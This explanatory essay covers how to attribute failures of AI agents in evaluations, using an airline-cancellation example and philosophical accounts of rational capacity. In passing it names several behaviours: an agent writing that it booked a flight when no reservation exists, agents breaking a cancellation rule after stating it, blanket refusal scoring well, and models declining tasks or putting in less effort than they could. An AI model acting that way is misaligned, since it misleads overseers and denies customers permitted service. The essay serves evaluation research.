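# Telling reasoning failures from perception and tool failures in evaluations of AI agents

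## Where a run can go wrong

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task in several steps and acts by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database or a booking system. Developers and outside testers evaluate agents by setting them tasks and grading the results. When an agent fails, the grade alone does not show why. The model may have reasoned badly from good information, misread its input, or never received the information it needed. A tool or the surrounding software may have broken down, or the grader may have marked a good result as bad. Telling these causes apart, which researchers call failure attribution, matters because a failing grade is easily mistaken for evidence that the model cannot reason.

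### The parts of an agent

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into two elements, a language model and a harness. The model takes text, and often images, as input and produces text. On its own, it cannot look up or cancel a booking. The harness is the code around the model that makes such actions possible. It selects the model's input, carries out the calls the model writes, and determines when the attempt ends.

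A tool is a function that the harness offers to the model. The model requests it by writing a call, which consists of the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. The environment is whatever the tools read and change, such as a database, a file system or a website. The grader, which is separate from all of these, is the code, second model or human judge that scores the result.

A run is one attempt at a task, from the first input to the grade. The run record is a log of what the model saw and wrote, the tool calls it made and what they returned. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this log from the outcome, because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists in the database.

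Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) formalize the agent loop in *MedicalHarness*. At step *t*, a harness procedure *C* builds the context from the current state, *c*ₜ = *C*(*s*ₜ), where the state includes the history, the files and the remaining budget. The model samples an action *a*ₜ from a probability distribution that depends on *c*ₜ. A procedure *U* executes the action, collects the resulting observation and updates the state to *s*ₜ₊₁. A procedure *T* checks whether to stop. If *C* leaves a fact out of the context, the model cannot use it at that step, however well it reasons. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a score as a property of the model and harness together. In their medical tasks, the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance in outcomes.

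### One step through the chain

τ-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), puts an agent at the customer-service desk of a simulated airline, with a simulated customer on the other side and a rulebook in its instructions. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined its successor, τ²-bench, and points out that the airline's booking software does not check whether a ticket qualifies for cancellation. Only the agent stands between a forbidden cancellation and the database.

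In a simplified case, a customer asks to cancel her reservation because her plans have changed. The rules allow this only for flexible fares and for customers with travel insurance. She has a basic economy ticket and no insurance, so a good agent refuses the request and leaves the reservation unchanged.

The step begins with the state of the world, here the fare the customer actually holds. A lookup tool fetches her reservation, and the harness places the result in the model's context as the observation. The model has to read the observation, taking "basic economy, no insurance" as the facts about this ticket. It has to reason from those facts and the rule to a conclusion, then choose an action, in this case closing the request without a change. It issues the action by writing a call in the format the harness expects. The harness passes the call to the airline's software, which executes it.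 When the run ends, the grader compares the reservation database with an answer key, which lists the state a correct agent would have left.

Any of these links can break. Four kinds of failure cover the stretch from the world to the executed call:

- *Access failure*: information or a tool that the task needs never reaches the model, or reaches it in a false or outdated state.
- *Perception failure*: the information reaches the model, and the model misreads it.
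- *Reasoning failure*: the model has the relevant information, has read it correctly, and draws a conclusion or makes a choice that the information does not support.
- *Execution failure*: the model settles on the right action but issues it wrongly, or the software does not carry it out.

Reading and reasoning both happen inside the model, and nothing in the run record marks where one ends and the other begins, so the line between perception and reasoning failures is probably the hardest to draw in practice. A reasoning failure also takes the most proof, because an evaluator first has to show that the information reached the model and that the model read it correctly.

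### The same cancellation, five times

Suppose the run ends with the reservation cancelled, and the grader reports that the rules forbid this cancellation. At least five different sequences of events can lead to that result.

A run can go wrong because a tool returns a stale record. The customer had switched from a flexible fare to basic economy an hour earlier, but the lookup tool returned a copy stored before the switch. The model read "flexible", applied the rule and cancelled, which was correct given that record, so this is an access failure. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists this pattern, in which a tool call succeeds but returns an old snapshot, among failures of agents in production. *RITE* (2026), which deals with shopping agents, treats such a value as a silent error, wrong in content but valid in form, and separates it from reasoning failures. The fault may also lie outside the tool.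 *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) argues that a value passes through the agent, wrapper code, programming interface and tool, and that losing a qualifier along the way can change how the agent interprets a result without stopping execution.

If the customer had mentioned the switch in her message, the model would have had evidence against the record, and cancelling without checking further would have been poor reasoning as well as bad access. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) tests this situation. A program between the agent and the tool alters the result of a successful call but leaves the source data intact, so the agent could find the true value by checking. The scoring distinguishes agents that adopt the false value without checking, agents that check but adopt it anyway, and agents that recover.

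Alternatively, the record was right and the model misread it. The screen listed two tickets, hers and her daughter's, and the model took the fare from the wrong row. It may well have applied the rule correctly, but to the wrong ticket. This is a perception failure, and published schemes tend not to separate it from reasoning failures. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, annotated 170 failed runs. In each of four groups of tasks, they assigned between a fifth and about a third of the failures to misinterpretation of tool output. They define this as reasoning incorrectly about what a tool returned, which can cover a misread row as well as a bad inference from a row the model read correctly. Annotators for *MCP-Atlas* (2026) likewise used a single label, interpretation error, for misreading data, miscalculating with it and ignoring a key constraint, although ignoring a constraint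 that the model has read and understood is a reasoning failure. So for a good part of the recorded failures, the label doesn't show whether the model misread the data or reasoned badly about it.

When people think of a failed run, they usually picture a reasoning failure, in which the model has all the information it needs and reads it correctly but makes a bad decision. In one run, the model wrote that the ticket was basic economy without insurance and quoted the rule. When the customer pleaded, it cancelled the ticket anyway, though neither the facts nor the rule supported that choice.

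A model can also reach the right answer and fail to act on it. For example, it concludes that the ticket does not qualify and writes that it will close the request, but then issues the call that cancels the reservation. In other runs, the model issues the correct call and a faulty wrapper maps it to the wrong function. Both are execution failures, but only the first is the model's error. Taxonomies classify that error differently. *Sentry* (2026) counts an action that contradicts the agent's stated plan as a reasoning and grounding failure, while *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) counts it as an action failure. The right category is unclear because the written reasoning may not be what produced the action. If it wasn't, the model may have decided on the wrong call rather than failed to carry out the right decision.

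The remaining possibility is that the answer key is wrong. In that case, the customer did have insurance and the rules allowed the cancellation, but whoever wrote the key overlooked this, so the grader failed an agent that had acted correctly. Faulty keys are not rare in the real airline tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* leaderboard uses only 26 of τ-bench's original 50, leaving out those with known faults in grading or specification. Some of the discarded keys required cancellations that the policy forbids. An agent could pass those tasks only by breaking the rules, so a bad key can hide a reasoning failure as well as make a correct run look like one. *SABER* (2025) argues that annotation errors and underspecified tasks artificially lowered scores, and it came with a corrected version of the benchmark. Sierra, which maintains τ-bench, has also published corrections.

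### Causes outside the chain

A task can be defective because no reading of the policy permits its answer key, which Cao calls an annotation conflict. It can also be defective because the policy leaves room for several defensible actions, which Cao calls a loophole, and the key accepts only one. In the airline rules, passengers on basic economy may upgrade their cabin, and passengers on other fares may change their flight. The rules don't specify whether a basic economy passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. Allowing this and refusing it are both defensible under the policy, but the grader fails an agent for one of them. Anthropic reports that on a τ²-bench flight-booking problem, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and gave the user a better solution than the expected one, but failed the test as written.

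The other outside cause is that the model does not really try. It may decline a task on safety grounds, or stop early and put in less work than it could. A low grade is then not evidence that the model is unable to do the task. Failure schemes barely cover this. The nearest category in *AgentRx*, guardrails triggered, covers runs blocked by safety policies or external access restrictions. It accounts for about a fifth of the 44 failed runs from Magentic-One, a system of several agents for web and file tasks. The category groups refusals by the model with cases where a website blocks the agent's browser, which are access failures. Refusal can also be graded as success. On the example task, an agent that declines to touch any reservation gets a perfect score because it never cancels a forbidden one.

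### Why "tool-use error" is too coarse a label

Many analyses have a category called tool-use error, or something similar, that cuts across all of these distinctions. An agent that picks the wrong tool has usually reasoned badly about what the task requires, but if the tool's description was misleading, the agent received false information. A malformed call, with a missing argument or a broken format, is an execution failure. A dead service is an access failure because the agent can't reach a tool the task needs. If the service breaks down while carrying out an action the agent has already chosen, it is better called an execution failure.

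*APEX-Accounting* (2026) groups four problems under the heading "tool use failure": using no tool, choosing the wrong one, operating the right one badly and misunderstanding its output. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) synthesize 27 papers and derive a tool cluster that is about as mixed. *UniACE* (2026) instead counts calls with invalid parameters as decision-level failures, alongside reasoning errors, and reserves the execution level for timeouts and exhausted limits.

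Such a label can conceal differences between models. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on a mix of questions that required a tool and questions that did not. On the questions that required one, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B used the tool properly at similar rates (65% and 63%), but the Llama model ignored the returned result about twice as often (11% against 5%). On the questions that needed no tool, the Llama model called one 78% of the time, while the Qwen model never did.

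Evaluators can even attribute a failure to a model that never ran. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) distinguish the semantic step of choosing the right tool from the protocol step of writing a call that the harness can parse. They tried to measure the protocol step on small models running on local machines. Ollama, a program that serves such models, rejected every request that offered tools to Phi-3 or Gemma-3 before it reached the model. The harness retried, then stopped and logged a generic error message as if the model had produced it. A routine analysis of that log gives both models a score of 0% for tool calling. The same model files responded to the same request under a different serving program.

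### Different repairs, different claims

| History | Diagnosis | Repair | What follows about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale record | Access failure | Fetch live data, or put a date on each record | Nothing about its judgement on cancellations; perhaps something about how readily it checks |
| Misreading | Perception failure | A clearer layout, or a model that reads such screens better | It misread this record; its grasp of the rule remains open |
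| Bad decision | Reasoning failure | Training or clearer instructions | It broke a rule that it had in view, with the facts straight |
| Wrong call | Execution failure | Compare each call with the stated decision; fix the wrapper | Its stated conclusion was right |
| Wrong answer key | Defective grader | Correct the key | It did the task |

Some engineers already treat these failures separately. The *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026), a set of add-on components for agents, has separate components to fix broken call syntax, catch wrong tool calls, check tool output for subtle errors, and improve poor tool descriptions. None of them would help much with a model that understands a rule and breaks it.

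It is harder to say how often ordinary software is at fault. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects. They traced 28% to mismatched data formats and another 22% to changes in external software the projects depend on. But the faults came from issue reports and code fixes, which developers file much more often when software breaks than when a model shows poor judgement, so these percentages don't carry over to failed evaluation runs.

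A check in the booking software can block every forbidden cancellation without any diagnosis of the agent's error. Cao counted 32 rule checks in the tools for τ²-bench's retail tasks and 18 in those for the airline tasks, and found that the retail tools closed the gaps in the written rules before any agent could act on them. Such checks are good engineering for an airline, but they remove the evidence an evaluator needs, because the final database is the same whether the model would have cancelled or refused.

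A claim about the model requires the diagnosis in any case. Even a confirmed bad decision is a single event, and a claim about the agent's capacity, meaning what it would do across a range of similar requests, requires more than one run. A wrong diagnosis can also lead to the wrong fix. If a developer mistakes the stale record for a bad decision and trains the model to be stricter about cancellations, the agent will turn away customers with valid tickets, and the lookup tool will keep returning old fares.

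## What it means to be able to respond to reasons

An evaluator who calls a forbidden cancellation a reasoning failure needs a standard for what a rational agent would have done with the same information. To make a claim about the agent's capacity, the evaluator also needs an account of what it means to be able to do something and still fail to do it. Philosophers have worked on both questions as they apply to people, starting from the idea of a reason, which is a fact that counts in favour of a belief or an action. For example, a customer's lack of insurance is a reason to refuse her cancellation.

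### Rationality as a capacity

In *Reason, Reasons and Normativity*, Joseph Raz (2008) describes Reason, with a capital R, as the general capacity to recognise and respond to reasons. He stresses "general" because other processes also bring behaviour into line with reasons, but only with reasons of a particular kind. For example, hunger makes an animal eat when it needs food, and instinct keeps it away from fire. A creature with Reason can in principle recognise any reason that applies to it, and can reflect on whether an apparent reason really is one. It doesn't have to deliberate every time. Experienced people respond to familiar reasons at once, but can still use their rational powers to correct a mistake.

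This can look circular, since it explains Reason by reasons and reasons by Reason. Raz answers that Reason can malfunction. If reasons were whatever an agent recognised as reasons, the agent could never be wrong about them, so something else must determine what they are. In the airline case, the reasons depend on the rulebook and the facts about the ticket, not on the agent's own explanation of why it cancelled.

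Raz also holds that a mental power belongs to this capacity if someone can exercise it in a way that is irrational in itself, and not only because something else is irrational. Deliberation passes this test, and so does decision, because a person who decides against their own better judgement is irrational even if they reasoned well beforehand. Memory and concentration fail it, because even a bad lapse of memory is not irrational. Raz treats these as ancillary powers, and puts perception among the powers that supply the input for reasoning.

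This is close to the line between perception failures and reasoning failures in an agent. It also gives a reason to class the case of the agent that quoted the rule and then gave in to the customer's pleading as a reasoning failure, since the agent's stated conclusion was correct but its choice went against it. The narrow boundary has the drawback of leaving out perception, though. The abstract of an earlier paper, Raz's *Explaining normativity* (1999), lists both the capacity to perceive how things are and the ability to respond appropriately as part of what makes us persons. An airline deciding whether to rely on an agent cares about both, because an agent that reasons well but constantly misreads fares is no use to it.

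According to Raz (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality*, "rationality" can refer to the capacity or to the way someone exercises it. An agent can therefore have the capacity and still exercise it badly in one run. It is hard to say what this means when the run record shows only the failure.

Michael Smith addresses this difficulty in *Rational Capacities* with cases that Hieronymi (2007) sets out at length in *Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame*. In two of them, John's opponent in a philosophical argument asks him a question that he fails to answer. Ignorant John goes home and learns the answer by reading some papers. Blanking John thinks of the answer on the drive home and is annoyed because he knew it all along. Both performed the same way in the conversation, but it seems right to say that only Blanking John could have answered. Fluky John does get the answer right, but it occurs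 to him for no reason that he can make out, and he didn't have the capacity to get it right.

Smith concludes that it takes "whole rafts of possibilities" to show a capacity, rather than any single one. To find out whether John could have answered a question, we consider how he would answer many similar questions that differ slightly in wording, content and timing. Blanking John would get them right, whereas Ignorant John and Fluky John would systematically fail.

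In making this comparison, Smith holds fixed the relevant properties of John's brain and sets aside everything else that could affect what he thinks. He does this to handle a further case, in which a scientist has tampered with Blanking John's brain to make him blank. Removing the scientist might take a larger change to the world than curing Ignorant John's ignorance, but the interference doesn't show that Blanking John lacks the capacity. A stale lookup or a faulty wrapper can interfere with an AI agent in the same way. An evaluator can't set these faults aside in thought, as a philosopher can, and has to make sure that the tools work.

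Smith adds that a common underlying structure must explain the correct answers. If John had a separate, unrelated mechanism for each wording of each question, his correct answers would not amount to a rational capacity.

The cases of John concern what someone can think of. Smith's main example, from Gary Watson, is a woman who takes a drink that will leave her unfit to meet her obligations. She may be reckless and judge that the drink is worth it. She may be weak-willed and drink despite judging that she should not. Or she may be compulsive, judging that she should not drink but unable to resist the desire. An agent's written reasoning, if it can be trusted, may separate the reckless case from the other two. Weakness and compulsion would look the same in the record of a single run, so only the agent's behaviour in other runs could help to tell them apart.

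John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, writing on moral responsibility, likewise require that an agent can both recognise reasons and act on them. An agent that writes "not eligible" and then cancels has apparently recognised the reason but failed to act on it. As Sekatskaya (2026) summarises Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 account in *Against Coercion*, an agent is weakly responsive to reasons if it has a mechanism that would, in at least one alternative scenario, recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act accordingly. This condition is very weak, since a single such scenario is enough to meet it.

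Smith wants to use the account of capacity to determine when blame is appropriate. Hieronymi objects that people often face legitimate moral demands they cannot yet meet, and that they usually develop their abilities by being held to such demands. On her view, blame requires only much more general capacities, such as being able to form and revise beliefs and intentions. Her argument is about people, but it also helps evaluators of agents avoid treating an incapacity as a reason to relax a requirement. If tests show that an agent lacks the capacity to apply the cancellation rule, the airline can better predict what the agent will do, but still has no reason to accept forbidden cancellations.

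### Coherence, possessed reasons and the misread screen

Other philosophers judge rationality by a person's attitudes at the time. On one view, rationality is coherence among a person's beliefs and intentions. The simplest violation is holding two contradictory beliefs, and another is failing to intend what one believes one ought to do. John Broome, in *Practical reason*, distinguishes rationality from normativity, which concerns what there is reason to do. He holds that a person's rationality depends only on the properties of their mind.

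The rival view is that rationality is responding correctly to the reasons one has. Errol Lord and Benjamin Kiesewetter have defended versions of it, and Jenkin (2025), in *Encapsulated Failures*, formulates a requirement of this kind that beliefs must respond to all of the agent's relevant reasons. A reason is relevant to a belief if it bears on whether the belief is true. That France borders Switzerland is relevant to whether one can drive from Paris to Bern, but not to whether cheddar is a cheese.

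The requirement covers only reasons the agent possesses, not every consideration that exists in the world. Jenkin holds that an agent possesses a reason if it can use that reason to guide its inferences or actions. This condition is harder to apply when different parts of a mind do not share information. She also holds that a belief need not respond to a reason that is too complex for any human mind to grasp, or one that the agent misses because its attention is wholly on something more important.

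The agent that cancelled the mother's ticket saw two tickets on the screen and read the daughter's flexible fare as the mother's. If rationality is coherence, the agent did nothing irrational, because it believed that the mother's fare was flexible and that the rules let flexible fares be cancelled, and it acted on both beliefs. For Raz, the fault lies in an ancillary power. He points out that reasoning usually relies on propositions that the reasoner doesn't examine at the time, so even successful reasoning shows only that its conclusion is warranted if those propositions are. Here, the unexamined proposition was that the mother's fare was flexible.

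The verdict is less clear if rationality is responding to possessed reasons, because it depends on whether the agent possessed the information about the true fare. The correct row was in the model's context, so in one sense it was available. But if the model picked up only "flexible", it could not use "basic economy" in its decision, and it responded correctly to what it had. If it picked up both values and then overlooked "basic economy", it possessed a reason against cancelling and failed to respond to it. The evaluator has to run an experiment to find out which happened.

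All three views can therefore treat the misreading as something other than bad reasoning. They differ on a second agent, which reads the right row, understands the rule, and decides that the airline must make exceptions for sympathetic customers, though nothing in the rulebook supports this. The agent's beliefs and action may still fit together perfectly, in which case it would pass a test of coherence alone. But it would fail a test of whether it responds to the reasons it possesses, because it had the rulebook in view when it formed the unsupported belief.

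The possessed-reasons standard seems the best of these for diagnosing a single run. Coherence is too easy to satisfy, since an agent can invent any premise that would justify its action. A standard based on all the facts would be too strict, since the agent would be at fault for the stale record. The capacity accounts are more useful when the evaluator wants to go from one bad decision to a claim about the agent.

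### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish between what a system does and what it can do. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky (1965), they use "competence" for the internal knowledge behind an ability and "performance" for the behaviour that an observer sees. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) cite the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone (2020) for this formulation, but reword it to avoid assuming that models have knowledge as people do. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

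Competence and performance don't always match. A student may do well on a test by cheating, or know the material but panic and do badly. According to Millière and Rathkopf, psychologists allow for both possibilities in people, but researchers who study language models almost always consider only whether a model has scored well without competence. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this comes from a reasonable wish not to credit models with human abilities too readily. The resulting mistake, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to assume that failing a test of some competence always shows that the competence is missing, when some other factor may have caused the failure.

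One of their examples is a grammar experiment by Hu and Frank (2024), who asked models which of two sentences was better English and separately compared the probabilities the models assigned to each sentence. The probabilities gave different and often better results. A model can fail at the extra task of judging sentences explicitly while still distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In another example, an earlier study had found that people did better than models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When Lampinen (2023) put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as the people or better.

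A model may also fail a difficult problem when it must answer at once, but solve it when it can use more computation by writing out more intermediate steps. A competing process inside the model can interfere as well. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and found that a network could already contain a general method for the problem while answers it had memorised earlier still lowered its score.

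The charge of one-sidedness is easy to overstate, since several of these examples come from researchers who did ask whether a system had an ability despite a bad score. But the charge is stronger for agents. An agent must handle call formats, long histories and a harness that determines what it sees, and problems with any of these can make it fail a test even if it has the ability being tested.

It is harder to decide what counts as auxiliary. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. Writing a tool call in the right format is independent of judging whether a customer may cancel, but comparing her fare with the rule is the judgement itself. Other cases are open to dispute. Webb and colleagues found that models did well at analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell found that performance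 fell when the alphabet was scrambled, and took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. A similar argument could arise at the airline desk if the rules allowed cancellation within 24 hours of booking and the agent got the time difference wrong.

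A defender of a model could blame any failure on an auxiliary factor, but that explanation makes a testable prediction. If the call format caused the failure, performance should recover when the evaluator stops requiring that format. If it doesn't recover, the explanation loses most of its support.

### Turning the idea into a measurement

An evaluator can apply Smith's rafts of possibilities to an agent by running it on many similar cases, some with a given reason present and some without it. A simple score is then

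responsiveness = P(act | reason present) − P(act | reason absent)

where P(act | reason present) is the probability that the agent takes the action when the reason for it holds. The score applies only if the relevant information reaches the agent and the tools work, and the evaluator has to establish this separately. A score of 1 means that the agent always acts when the reason is there and never when it is absent. A score of 0 means that the reason makes no difference to how often it acts, and a negative score means that it acts more often without the reason. Medical statisticians use the same subtraction, under the name of Youden's index, to judge diagnostic tests.

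In the airline example, the act is refusing a cancellation, and the reason is that the rules forbid the cancellation. An agent might handle 20 forbidden requests and 20 permitted ones.

| Requests | Refused | Cancelled | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 forbidden | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| 20 permitted | 17 | 3 | 15% |

Its responsiveness is 18/20 − 17/20 = 0.05. The agent refuses nearly everyone, and whether the rules forbid the cancellation has almost no effect on what it does. It would still score well on a benchmark made up only of forbidden requests. An agent that refused every request would have a responsiveness of 0.

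A second imaginary agent refuses 14 of the 20 forbidden requests and one of the permitted ones. Its score is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. It refuses fewer of the forbidden requests than the first agent, 70% against 90%, but its decisions depend much more on whether the rule forbids the request. The airline might still worry more about the six forbidden cancellations than about customers wrongly turned away. Responsiveness measures how much the reason affects the decision, not how much harm each kind of mistake does, so it can't replace a count of the errors.

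Forty runs also leave a good deal of uncertainty. If the runs are independent, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.15 to 0.25 for the first agent's score. That rules out a strong response to the rule but is consistent with a weak response or none. At these rates, narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side of the score would take more than 300 runs of each kind.

The condition about information and tools is essential, because misreading pulls the score towards zero. Say the agent refuses with probability *a* when it takes a request to be forbidden and with probability *b* when it takes it to be permitted, so that *a* − *b* is its responsiveness to the situation as it understands it. Let *m* be the share of forbidden requests that it misreads as permitted, and *n* the share of permitted requests that it misreads as forbidden. If misreading does not otherwise affect how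 it decides, then

P(refuse | forbidden) = *a*(1 − *m*) + *bm*

P(refuse | permitted) = *an* + *b*(1 − *n*)

and the difference between the two comes to (*a* − *b*)(1 − *m* − *n*). An agent that reasons perfectly but misreads a fifth of the records in each direction would score 0.6. An evaluator who had not checked its reading would take it for an agent that often ignores the rule. Stale records have the same effect on the score, with the lookup tool as the source of the mistakes.

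The evaluator can also apply the subtraction separately to the agent's stated judgements and its actions, following Fischer and Ravizza's distinction between recognising reasons and acting on them. Suppose an agent writes that a request is not eligible in 19 of 20 forbidden cases and 2 of 20 permitted ones, but refuses only 11 of the forbidden requests and the same 2 permitted ones. Its judgements score 0.85 and its actions 0.45, so most of its failures come after it has stated the right answer. This comparison depends on the written judgement, which may not be what guides the agent's action.

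### Which cases count as similar

The main objection to the measure is that the score depends on which cases the evaluator treats as similar. For example, an agent might refuse every request involving a basic economy ticket and allow every other request, without checking for insurance. It refuses all the forbidden cases, which are basic economy tickets without insurance. If the permitted cases are all flexible fares, it allows them all and scores 1. If they are all basic economy tickets with insurance, it refuses them all and scores 0. With an equal mix of the two, it scores 0.5.

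Smith's account doesn't remove the problem. He asks about "slight variations" on the question John heard, but how slight they must be is a matter of judgement. An agent can pass by recognising the wording if the variations are too close to the original, while variations that are too different test some other ability.

A natural reply is to fix the range of cases before running the agent. The evaluator lists the fares, the kinds of insurance and the ways of asking, and says how many cases of each kind the test contains. This stops anyone from choosing cases afterwards to get the score they want. It also makes the claim more exact, because the score describes the agent's responsiveness only over that range.

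Choosing the range in advance answers only part of the objection, because the range can still be a bad one. An evaluator who chose in advance to use only flexible fares as the permitted cases would still give the basic economy agent a perfect score. Two careful evaluators may also choose different ranges and get different results, and both may be correct, because they describe different capacities.

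Watson's treatment of weakness of will suggests one way to choose the range. He separates weakness from compulsion by the self-control we can normally expect of people, so his standard comes from ordinary life and not from the individual's psychology. The corresponding range for an airline would be the requests its desk normally gets. That range is sensible if the airline wants to know how the agent will behave in service. It may be a poor choice for testing whether the agent follows the rule, because insured basic economy tickets might be so rare that the fare alone nearly always gives the right answer. For that purpose, the range should include many cases in which the rule and the likely shortcuts give different answers. It also helps to score each kind of case separately, because the basic economy agent's scores of 1 and 0 are far more informative than its average of 0.5.

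The two cases in a pair should differ as little as possible except in the reason. If customers with forbidden requests also plead for longer, the score will mix the effect of the rule with the effect of the pleading. Changing "no insurance" to "insurance" in an otherwise identical case avoids this, as long as nothing else in the conversation reveals the change.

Even a well-chosen range of cases can't establish the common structure Smith requires. Millière and Rathkopf make a similar point with addition. A system that looks up memorised sums is not competent at adding, however many answers it gets right, because it can't deal with new numbers. An agent that had memorised the right decision for every case on a published list would score 1 on that list. Keeping some cases secret makes success by memorisation less likely, but a score on fresh cases still doesn't show what mechanism produced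 it.

A high score also does not show why one particular run failed. An agent may respond well to the rule overall but fail to do so whenever a customer mentions a death in the family. To say that the agent could have refused in that run, as Blanking John could have answered in that conversation, the evaluator has to test it on cases close to that run or retest the failed step in isolation.

### Whether such norms apply to models at all

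So far, the evaluator has judged the agent from outside, by comparing what it did with what the information supported. Whether a language model can be rational or irrational at all is a separate question. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish two senses of "rational". In the deflationary sense, a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do. In the representational sense, its behaviour must also arise in the proper way from internal states that represent the world, such as beliefs. A toaster has no such states, so the norms of rationality do not apply to it and it is arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, because those norms apply to people and contradictory beliefs violate them.

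To determine whether coherence norms apply to models, Hofweber and colleagues consider what makes a state a belief. They hold that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant when one is not. A model trained only to predict text has internal states whose function is to get the probabilities of the next word right. Even if those states represent the world, a false one isn't defective so long as it helps with the prediction. On this argument, a purely pre-trained model has no beliefs.

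Developers usually train models further, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the training favours answers like the highly rated ones. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the raters reward truthfulness, the model's internal states can acquire truth as a standard. Those states can then be beliefs, and coherence norms can apply to them. On this view, the norms apply to some language models but not to others. The agents that evaluators test mostly run on models with further training, so the norms may apply to them.

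The argument depends on what the ratings reward. Sekatskaya, discussing a different question, notes that raters make mistakes and are influenced by formatting and apparent confidence, so training may reward approval more than truth. If so, it is unclear whether the standard for the states that training shapes is truth or only the raters' approval.

Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim. They take the probability that the model would assent to a sentence stating the claim, after excluding irrelevant responses and rescaling the remaining probabilities. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, objects that this works only for a model with no aim except reporting the truth, a limit Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge. If a model also aims to spare someone's feelings, the probabilities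 show what it is likely to say, which may differ from what it believes. A customer-service agent has to be both truthful and polite, so the objection applies to agents like the one at the airline desk.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback cannot respond to norms at all. On her account, a system really governed by norms must treat some boundaries as constraints that no benefit can outweigh. It must also have an alarm that stops it when it is about to cross one, without calculating costs and benefits. Reinforcement learning from human feedback compresses every value, such as accuracy, politeness and safety, into a single number and trains the model to maximise it. Sarma infers that everything in the resulting system is open to trade-offs and that no part of it operates independently of the maximising.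 She accepts that such a system can very closely imitate behaviour that responds to norms, but holds that it remains an instrument.

The weakest step is the inference from how developers train a model to how the trained model works. Training pushes a model towards outputs that earn a high reward, but it doesn't follow that the model chooses each output by maximising a quantity. Sekatskaya similarly argues that people who call language models mere text predictors confuse the training objective with the mechanism that achieves it. Using a single number during training would not rule out a mechanism that halts at certain boundaries, if training could produce one. Whether any current model contains such a mechanism is an empirical question.

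Sarma's standard is also more demanding than the accounts of reasons above. Jenkin allows that other considerations can outweigh a reason, and responding to reasons often means weighing one against another. A ban on weighing suits a strict rule, such as the airline's rule on cancellations, but it can't be a requirement for responding to reasons in general.

Sekatskaya, by contrast, thinks that current models arguably already respond to reasons in Fischer and Ravizza's weak sense, because they set themselves subgoals, keep their answers consistent, and balance instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless when these conflict. Someone asked for an opinion on a friend's mediocre novel faces the same sort of conflict, and no fixed rule resolves it. These examples make the claim plausible, but without a controlled comparison they don't show whether a model is responding to the reasons or habitually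 giving tactful answers. The claim is also modest, because the weak condition only requires an agent to recognise and act on the relevant reason in one of the alternative cases. An agent with a responsiveness of 0.05 might meet it.

Fleig-Goldstein accepts that it is unclear what it means for a causal system to be sensitive to reasons, and doubts that researchers will soon be able to read a model's beliefs from its internal states. He looks instead for behaviour that would show commitment to a norm. He proposes that when a committed system's limits change, it switches to a suitable strategy and keeps performing as well as the new limits allow. Conformity alone is a poor test of commitment, because a system can conform by accident and a committed system can still break the norm by mistake. At the airline desk, an evaluator might reduce the amount of text the agent can process and see whether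 it switches to checking only the fare and the insurance, or starts guessing. This is a stricter test than comparing refusal rates, but the evaluator has to know the best possible performance under each limit, which is much easier to work out for a board game than for a conversation with a customer.

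## Checking the task, the tools and the grader first

A run that no agent could have passed is not evidence about an agent's reasoning. One task in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, was a question about the battery percentage. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), the task was impossible because the system folder that should describe the power supply was empty. An agent could look in the right folder, correctly conclude that there was no reading, and get the same failing grade as an agent that never looked.

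*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises evaluators to rule out faults in the grader and the environment before they blame the agent. A missing dependency, outdated test data or a wrong permission can make a correct action look like a mistake. Checking these first also saves work, because a fault in a task affects every run of that task, while a diagnosis of bad reasoning applies to only one run.

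The same behaviour can result from a fault in the agent or in the test. In an example from *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), an AI travel agent proposes a purchase beyond its budget. If the system represented the budget correctly, the agent is at fault. But if the designers left a real accessibility rule out of the simulation, an agent that breaks the rule may not have chosen badly. The paper would also allow a run's verdict to stay contested, for example when two source systems have conflicting records of whether a parcel was shipped.

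### The checks

Before running the agent, the evaluator can submit the reference solution, the answer the task's designer considers correct, and check that the grader passes it. *ProbeAgent* (2026), an automated system for diagnosing failures, validates reference solutions and graders before it explains any failed run. In the airline desk example, the evaluator would handle the request by hand, using the agent's tools, and then grade the resulting database.

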